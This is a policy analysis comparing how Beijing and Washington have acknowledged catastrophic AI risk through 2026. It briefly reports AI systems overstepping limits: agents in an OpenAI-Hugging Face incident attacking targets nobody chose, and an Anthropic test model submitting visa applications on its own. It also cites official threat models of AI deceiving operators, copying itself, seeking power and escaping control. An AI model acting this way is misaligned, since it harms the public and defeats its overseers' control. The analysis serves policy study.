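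Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks also reached readers in China through Science and Technology Daily, a national newspaper. In it, Xi calls for human 管控 of AI, a word that combines management with control and that officials often use about regulation. A Chinese reader might therefore think of government supervision before thinking of AI escaping human control. The word choice is limited evidence, though, because the Chinese statement from the Shanghai conference uses 控制, the ordinary word for control.

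Xi raised the subject with Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua gave it one sentence, between cooperation against online fraud and a warning about Taiwan. The same day, Xi chaired a meeting of leaders from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). In his speech there, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC* (Xi, 2026), he described AI as an engine of growth and encouraged its "broad application". Speaking to business leaders the day before, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (Xi, 2026), he celebrated the large number of AI models coming from the region and proposed closer cooperation on AI to drive growth.

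At APEC, Xi left the subject of AI safety to a lower-ranking official. Chen Xu, who chaired the forum's senior officials' meeting, said on 17 November that members were focused on safe deployment and responsible use, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

These leaders all spoke in Chinese, so the English wording comes from translators. The table shows each statement's intended audience and where it falls on the scale.

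| Date | Speaker | Immediate audience | Audience at home | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier | Executives and politicians in Davos | Secondary | 1 |
| 25 April 2025 | Xi Jinping, party leader and president | The Politburo | The main audience | 1 |
| 26 July 2025 | Li Qiang, premier | AI conference in Shanghai | Yes, with foreign guests | 1 |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping | AI conference in Shanghai | Yes, with foreign guests | Between 1 and 2 |
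| 24 September 2026 | Xi Jinping | Trump and the press in Washington | Yes, through Chinese media | Between 1 and 2 |
| 19 November 2026 | Xi Jinping | Trump in Shenzhen | Probably, through Xinhua | Between 1 and 2 |

Xi's remarks about human control fall between two steps because they only hint at a catastrophe. Insisting that people keep control of AI implies that they could lose it, but Xi did not describe what would happen if they did. The governments at Bletchley, including China's, had been more explicit in 2023, when they wrote of "catastrophic" harm.

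### Policy documents that name the danger

Some Chinese officials have been much more explicit in writing than their leaders have been in speeches. At its Third Plenum in July 2024, six months before Ding went to Davos, the party's Central Committee resolved to set up a system for supervising AI safety (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The commitment appears in a long decision on reform, in a paragraph on public safety that also covers industrial accidents, food and drugs, and biosecurity. The Economist quoted a study guide's instruction to party officials to abandon "uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety".

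The Central Committee's document was domestic and of very high rank, so Beijing had not invented its concern with safety for a foreign audience. But the Committee did not say which dangers the system should address, and the word it used, 安全, can mean either "safety" or "security".

The AI Safety Governance Framework is more specific. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published it in September 2024. Among other dangers, it lists the possibility of future AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. Few governments had described loss of control so directly.

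TC260 revised the framework in September 2025 and made preventing loss of control (防范失控) one of its guiding principles. The new version treats loss of control as a possible threat to human survival and recommends circuit breakers that would let people halt a system in an extreme situation. It also covers the danger that AI could help people gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

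The framework reaches step 3 on the scale because it names catastrophic risks in an official document that shapes later standards. Companies don't have to follow it, so it falls short of step 4. China's policy has therefore gone further than its leaders' speeches, though it was written by people with much less power than Xi.

China's revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the matters officials should prepare for. Two months later, Xi likewise called for early warning and emergency response. But the plan is general and leaves the details to specialised plans, so it gives officials little help in deciding when to shut down a data centre or who may give the order.

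China also has something like the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted around the Paris summit in February 2025, is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and government-linked institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It gives foreign safety researchers an obvious Chinese counterpart, but it has no power of its own to inspect a company or stop a release. The word "development" in its name reflects the official view that safety and growth belong together.

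### Binding rules, mostly about content

China has regulated generative AI for longer and more strictly than the US federal government has. The main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Regulators still enforce this. On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's White House talks, the Shanghai financial news outlet Yicai reported that the city had added two newly registered services to its list.

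A government that can make companies register a model before release has a working brake in Ding's sense, so the important question is what it uses the brake for.

Most of the Chinese tests concern content. The measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. In February 2024, TC260 explained how companies should check compliance. It listed 31 risks in five groups, which cover violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable.

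Most of these tests provide little information about catastrophic risk. A model could refuse every question about the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and still give good advice on growing a dangerous virus. It could also pass the question bank and deceive the engineers who run it. TC260 advised companies to watch for long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but set no test or passing score for any of them.

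The measures also do not cover research or AI that a company uses internally without offering it to the public in China. Loss of control could begin with such a system, for instance a model that a laboratory uses to write its own code. Rules meant to prevent catastrophe would therefore need to cover models that the public never sees, even though rules designed to protect public opinion can reasonably leave them out.

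Since September 2025, another binding rule has required companies to label AI-generated text, images and video, which helps against fraud and rumours. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks and stronger safety supervision. That gives regulators a legal basis for catastrophic-risk tests if they want to introduce them. The amendment itself doesn't define when a model would be too dangerous to release.

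The content rules do not count towards step 4 on the scale, because they were not meant to prevent mass death or loss of control. But they could make it easier for China to license frontier models later. China would mainly need to add questions to a test that its companies already take, while an American government would have to create a licensing procedure and survive lawsuits from the companies.

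### What Chinese developers promise and test

Chinese companies have made several voluntary promises about safety. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The second promise is a brake, but no regulator can make Zhipu keep it.

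In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised measures such as dedicated safety teams and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These commitments are more likely than the Seoul ones to influence the whole industry, because more companies signed them and did so in front of their own regulators. But they are less demanding, because they include no comparable promise to stop.

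The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most thorough public testing. In July 2025 it published a framework for frontier risks, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, and a report assessing recent Chinese and foreign models against it. The laboratory tested the models for abilities relevant to cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and secret cooperation between AI systems. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark intolerable risk. Some models had crossed a yellow line, but none had crossed a red one.

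This work shows that Chinese scientists know how to test for catastrophic risks and can publish the results. It is weaker evidence about companies, since most of the leading ones had published no safety results by 2025. Some may test privately, but outsiders cannot check. Companies that expect regulators to ask for a content test also have less reason to pay for a bioweapons test that nobody requires.

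### China's offers to other countries

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It calls for human control of AI and for a system to test and rate AI risks, so that the strictest rules apply to the most dangerous uses. It also objects to countries using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to hold others back. Beijing has asked for both more safety and fewer restrictions on its access to technology ever since.

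Li's proposal of July 2025 became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi launched in Shanghai a year later. According to Xinhua's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026), the official statement from that conference, WAICO is the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI. It will be based in Shanghai, and any country may join. Roytburg counted 29 countries at the launch, none of them a major Western democracy.

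WAICO's stated purpose is to help developing countries speed up their AI development, improve their ability to innovate, use and govern AI, and narrow the gap with richer countries. Although its name may suggest an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, the statement does not give WAICO inspectors or a role in limiting frontier models.

Xi's promises at the launch were also about spreading AI. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for developing countries and give 30 countries access to an AI-powered weather warning system. It will also develop AI application centres with six international groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League. These offers would be useful to countries that have little AI, and would also give Chinese companies and standards a foothold there.

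The conference statement includes some of the strongest official Chinese language on frontier AI. It warns that frontier advances could threaten finance, electricity, communications and transport. It asks the world's leading AI companies to proceed with research and development "with a prudent attitude" (以审慎态度), put the necessary guardrails on large models and prevent systemic risks. It also calls for international crisis-management mechanisms against terrorists and organised criminals who misuse AI, and for clear limits on what AI agents may decide for themselves.

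The statement reaches step 2, since it identifies specific large-scale dangers and calls for AI to remain under human control. It comes closer than the brakes remark to asking for care in developing AI, not just in using it. But most of the world's leading AI companies in July 2026 were American, so it was easy for a Chinese chair to ask them for prudence. The statement does not oblige Chinese companies to do anything.

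### Sincerity, diplomacy and the party's own security

The main evidence that Chinese leaders are sincere about AI risk is what they and their officials have written for domestic use. The Third Plenum decision predates Trump's return to power and most of the current diplomacy. In April 2025, Xi asked the Politburo for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and 15 months later he repeated nearly the same list to foreign guests in Shanghai. He therefore seems to have told both audiences the same thing about risk, although he told only the Politburo to win.

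The revised Safety Governance Framework also supports this reading. It discusses loss of control in technical detail and includes countermeasures, which would be strange to do for publicity. A sceptic can reply that TC260 published the framework in English as well as Chinese, so it presumably hoped foreigners would notice.

The view that Chinese leaders are sincere about catastrophic risk is harder to reconcile with what they have required of companies. Beijing has held up purchases of American chips to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, and it has made companies rewrite their models' answers to political questions. By comparison, it has required little of Chinese developers to address catastrophic risk. Leaders may believe in the danger but think it is years away, or that China can leave the problem to the countries at the frontier.

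Chinese leaders may talk about AI risk for diplomatic reasons, because it makes the United States look reckless. Ding spoke in Davos the day after Trump's inauguration, and his unspoken message was that China is not the United States on AI policy, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China’s AI positions at Davos* (2025). Roytburg made a similar point about September 2026, when Xi's language let Beijing present itself as the responsible party while Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

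Diplomacy would also explain why warnings about AI so often come with a request. In Shanghai, Xi followed his call for human control of AI with an attack on the overuse of national security, and looser chip controls were among his main aims in Washington. China's partners have made similar arguments. Roytburg reported that Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The APEC speeches also fit this reading, since Xi talked about growth when he wanted trade and investment from his neighbours.

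Chinese leaders may still believe an argument that is useful to them in diplomacy. Diplomacy helps explain the timing and tone of their speeches, but not why the party included AI safety in a domestic decision in 2024.

"Control" may mostly mean control by the party. The best evidence is that the government has been most willing to bind its own companies through content rules. In November 2025 Xi led another Politburo study session, on governing the internet. CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) concluded that the party was still worried about its ability to control online discussion, but that Xi appeared to see AI as more of a help than a threat to that control.

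If CSET is right, concern for the regime gives Beijing a reason to build more AI, as long as the AI is obedient. The same concern could also make Beijing cautious about the most advanced systems. An AI that nobody could correct or stop would endanger the party as well as everyone else, and a party that tolerates no rival centre of power should find it especially alarming. So the leadership could care about loss of control for purely selfish reasons, and foreign governments could still work with it on that basis.

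One could separate these motives by watching what happens to a Chinese model that is politically reliable but dangerous, such as one that gives perfect answers about the party and is also skilled at designing pathogens. A government concerned only with its hold on power would probably allow the model's release, while one that took catastrophic risk seriously would stop it. The model would probably pass the 2024 registration tests.

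## What has the US government admitted about catastrophic risk?

The US government has already restricted frontier models that it considered dangerous. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreigner use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the company switched both off for everyone. But the department was worried about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, not about models acting on their own.

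In much of the American record since 2023, officials of both parties describe in some detail what an enemy or a criminal could do with AI, but say less about AI that people can no longer correct or stop. This has been especially true since January 2025, though there are exceptions, some of them recent.

### Biden's reporting duties

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Declaration. The order placed special duties on developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition in *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) gives three examples of such a threat. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.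 It might also find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets, or evade "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The last example comes close to loss of control in the strict sense, but engineers might still catch and correct a model that had deceived them.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights against theft, and their safety test results. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies did not need permission to release a model, and they did not have to hold back one that did badly in tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule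 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finalised it when Biden left office.

The order only just reached step 4, binding one's own developers, because it imposed a legal duty and explicitly tied that duty to catastrophic risk, including evasion of human control. No federal measure since has done both.

Biden issued a national security memorandum in October 2024. In it, the White House (2024) asked the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to examine at least two frontier models before release, with their developers' consent. Staff were to test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on their own, or automate the building of other models with these abilities. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that Biden also gave the National Nuclear Security Administration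 120 days to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

Biden's officials were just as concerned with rivals. When his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, introduced the memorandum, he said the United States had to deploy AI for national security faster than its rivals. He argued that making AI trustworthy would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down". Ding Xuexiang made much the same argument in Davos three months later, using brakes as an analogy.

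### What Trump revoked and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended its reporting duties. Three days later he signed another order (reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack) making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His stated objections were to barriers to innovation and "engineered social agendas", and he did not argue that Biden had been wrong about weapons or human control.

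In February the United States declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit, where Vance had said he did not come to talk about AI safety. China signed it. These decisions are weak evidence of what either government believed about catastrophic risk, because the statement was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable and contained little about catastrophe. Britain, which had started the series of summits, also refused to sign, partly because it thought the text dealt poorly with national security.

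In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he kept the testing and told staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreed in 2024 to give the institute early access to their models, continued to work with the renamed centre. Its staff also tested Chinese models, including DeepSeek's.

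It is sensible for a small testing body to focus on risks it can demonstrate, but this gives less weight to loss of control. Testers can show that a model writes working attack code, or that it deceives its operators in an experiment, but they can't show that people would permanently lose control of a more capable model.

The White House's Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledges several of the same dangers, despite its talk of winning. It says the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Because AI could help malicious people make pathogens, the plan calls for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. This admission reaches step 3 for misuse because it describes a mass-casualty danger in a plan that agencies work from.

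America's AI Action Plan concedes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It proposes a research programme on understanding and controlling models, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The plan mainly presents unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, so an official could support the programme without believing that AI might escape human control.

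### A voluntary review, cut from 90 days to 30

In May 2026, a month after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, the White House was preparing an order on government review of frontier models. A draft that Politico published on 22 May would have given officials access to a model for 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May at an event with technology executives, but cancelled because he disliked the text. According to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order*, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others had objected to the draft. On 2 June Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit, without a ceremony.

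Concern about China thus seems to have helped cut the review by two-thirds. The concern had some basis, since the best downloadable Chinese model trails the best American ones by about 90 days. But the programme was voluntary even in the earlier version, and a longer review would mostly have delayed sales, because a company can train its next model while officials examine the last one.

The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A new clearinghouse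 coordinates efforts to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

Trump specified that nothing in the executive order's section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. The White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

The dangers in the order all come from people. Adversaries might steal American technology, and criminals might use AI to break into computers. Trump did not mention loss of control or biological weapons. He told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, for illegal access. This would help little after an incident like the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents attacked targets nobody had chosen, because prosecutors would have no obvious person to charge.

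Trump signed a national security memorandum the same month, also with rivals in mind. He wanted the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and protect it from foreign theft and manipulation, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

### How export law stopped Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump had disclaimed mandatory licensing, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. He used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department require a single company to get a licence for a particular export without writing a general rule. Anthropic needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

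Anthropic disabled both models, Fable and Mythos, late that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). It cut off Americans too, to make sure it complied with the government's order, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described as unprecedented.

In a letter that Reuters obtained, Lutnick said the reason for the export controls was the risk of exploitation by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that officials feared users could get round the models' cybersecurity safeguards. She added that the government had to use export law because the country had no law specifically on AI safety.

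The department later authorised release to specific trusted partners. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The administration took the newest models of Anthropic, a leading American company, off the market worldwide. Anthropic's foreign researchers presumably lost access too, so the block may have slowed development as well as sales. In May Trump had been unwilling to risk the American lead for a voluntary review, but in June his government imposed a stop because it thought a rival might benefit from the models. American officials can evidently use the rivalry as a reason to hold a model back as well as a reason to hurry.

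The block still falls short of step 4. It covered one company for less than three weeks, and Lutnick's stated concern was foreign intelligence, not mass death or loss of control. It was also the wrong kind of restriction for a model that might misbehave on its own, because Americans could have kept using both models if Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality.

### Promises to police themselves

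In September several AI executives called for a slowdown, and Trump dismissed their warnings as a hoax. On 29 September he nevertheless signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

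Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's capacity for "tremendous self-policing", according to a Newsweek article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. He wanted it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff,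 according to Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that it also has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". One official's statement may therefore not represent the administration.

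The Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to a White House account, they did not discuss any new laws or rules.

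The Trump administration has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk that will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last topic comes close to an official inquiry into loss of control, but the phrase is ambiguous, because "control" next to "accountability" might mean little more than deciding who is responsible for a model. By asking for a report, the administration also admits only that there is a question, so this is somewhere between steps 1 and 2.

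Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among the leaders, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks to bypass a model's safeguards) and other problems. On 3 December the leaders and the companies set deadlines for four central goals of the accord. Companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord is still nonbinding, but the deadlines make it easier to see whether companies keep their promises.

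Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that companies would lead on safety and risk management while the task force assessed how adversaries misused AI. He expected that companies left to themselves would measure, among other things, how controllable and aligned their systems were. If this arrangement lasts through the charter period, the government will mainly study adversaries, and the companies will mostly judge for themselves whether they can control their systems.

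Independent government testing would be a check on those judgements. The Commerce Department's centre still exists, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

### Guardrails without robust regulation

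In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Taken literally, that would allow guardrails that reduced America's lead, which Trump was unwilling to accept in May.

On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that he warned in Shenzhen that day that regulation could hamper innovation. His call for careful management is compatible with his opposition to regulation if guardrails are promises like those in the accord. Both statements refer to risk in general terms, which is step 1.

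Some members of Congress want to go much further. In mid-September Garekar found only loose proposals, but by 4 December members had put forward three major ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under each, a regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models, and stronger state laws would stay in force. An earlier bipartisan draft, from June, would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Of the three newer proposals, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third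 parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. That limit conflicts most directly with the argument that competition with China rules out slowing down, because it would apply to American companies whatever China did, unless the government tied it to Chinese conduct. Yet the same competition is also driving an unusually broad consensus in Congress on AI legislation, according to the Newsweek reporting in *Media Monitor*.

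### Enemies, criminals and the models themselves

The record suggests that American officials admit a danger more readily when an enemy or a criminal could exploit it than when the danger comes from the AI itself. The table compares the main federal acts.

| Date | Act | Misuse by enemies or criminals | Loss of control | Binding on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Yes | Yes, as evasion of control | Yes, to report |
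| October 2024 | Biden's security memorandum | Yes | Partly, in tests of autonomous behaviour | No |
| July 2025 | Trump's Action Plan | Yes | Partly, as a research problem | No |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump's order on frontier models | Yes, mainly cyberattacks | No | No |
| 12 June 2026 | Licence requirement for Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes, for 18 days |
| October 2026 | Task force's request for a risk report | Yes | Probably, as "model control" | No |

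Trump told an audience by phone in September that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world", according to Garekar. Three months earlier, he had signed an order to defend the country against people who use AI agents for crime.

Biden's order is an exception because it listed evasion of human control alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The task force's first case is another exception. Its leaders took up the behaviour of an Anthropic test model, which Stan's report treats as rogue rather than as an attack by an outsider. In November, Bessent said that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, but this is only a partial exception because he was talking about how armed forces should use AI.

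The pattern therefore fits the Trump administration better than Biden's, and it fits the Trump administration's binding actions better than its statements. Since January 2025, federal officials have used research plans and a request for advice to discuss control of AI models, but they have imposed binding limits on frontier AI only to keep it from foreigners.

The US government may be readier to acknowledge misuse than loss of control because the evidence for misuse is better. The National Security Agency can measure a model's hacking skill, while experts still disagree about how likely loss of control is. The focus on misuse may also be politically convenient. The government can respond to the fear that China will misuse a model by guarding it, without slowing American AI development. Admitting that fast American development could lead to loss of control would weaken the case for speed.

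The events of 2026 give some support to the second explanation. Commerce blocked two models over what foreign spies might do with them, while the administration settled for voluntary promises after the Hugging Face incident. But that incident caused little damage, and the government had an export law for the foreign threat and no comparable law for threats that didn't involve foreigners. Any of the three bills would weaken the excuse that there is no such law, because the government could then block a dangerous model even if no foreigner used it.

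## How did both capitals answer the slowdown call of September 2026?

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down, and by the following Tuesday officials in Washington and Beijing had responded. They did so shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September.

Amodei also faced trouble at home. Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote in a post that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", as Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. The post had more than 170 million views. Amodei was therefore writing for Americans who were already alarmed, and some of what he wrote about China reads more like reassurance to Washington than an offer to Beijing.

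### What Amodei asked for

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He came to support a slowdown because of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. The speedup came mainly from AI systems helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He believed that even an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

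He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators check how the company trains its models, as well as the finished models, and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately.
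2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The terms for China were much harsher than the third step suggests. Amodei wrote that any slowdown had to be "limited by the lead" that American companies held, above all over the Chinese Communist Party, according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He wanted Washington to refuse China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to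 stop smuggling and the rental of chips abroad. He also wanted a crackdown on companies in authoritarian countries that train their models on American ones without permission.

The safety plan's timing depends on these demands, though they can look like an addition, perhaps to please American hawks. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. By the best public measures that autumn, the American lead was about three months in general ability and six or seven in cybersecurity. If the slowdown has to end when the lead runs out, American companies cannot gain a year unless the lead grows or China slows down too. Chip controls are a way to increase the lead, but they also give China a reason to refuse to slow down.

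### Who backed the call

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Shultz disliked most of what Amodei wrote about China but credited him with getting Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to talk to each other about safety. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories also signed an open letter asking for the ability to pace frontier AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

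The companies that endorsed a general slowdown promised nothing until everyone else agreed to it too. The essay's only commitment was Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators.

Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A leading company stands to gain from a general slowdown because its rivals are less likely to overtake it. But this doesn't explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, would agree to one. They may have been frightened as well, or they may have expected nothing to come of it.

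### What Washington replied

On 13 September, Trump played down calls for his administration to step in, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

The first remark is a rivalry narrative that doesn't address the danger, while the second denies that the danger exists. Anyone who believed the second would not need the first, because if the danger were imaginary, even a country with no rivals would have no reason to slow down.

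Despite their disagreement, Trump and Amodei both thought the United States was ahead in AI and should stay ahead. Amodei was willing to use that lead to make time for safety until it ran out, while Trump treated the lead itself as the goal.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, alleged regulatory capture, in which a company seeks rules to protect itself from competitors. Amodei had expected this, and mentioned in the essay that people had already accused Anthropic of it, along with hype and "doomerism". The charge has the same basis as Karpf's complaint, but Karpf saw it as a reason to regulate the companies, while the administration's allies have generally used it to argue against regulation.

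Commentators outside government also took Trump's side. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised the president's instincts. The title fairly summarizes the argument that slowing down helps a rival, but it fits Amodei's plan badly, because under that plan American companies would stop slowing down before China could pass them. A critic could still object that nobody knows the size of the American lead accurately enough to slow down safely, and that would be a good objection, given how much the published estimates differ.

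### What Beijing replied, and which ministry said it

News reports differ on who spoke for China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the commerce ministry had called the essay further proof of America's pursuit of "technological hegemony". The ministry used those words on 9 September, three days before the essay came out. It was responding to the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, which had accused Chinese companies the day before of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The mistake is understandable because the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, carried the ministry's remarks on the Monday after the essay came out.

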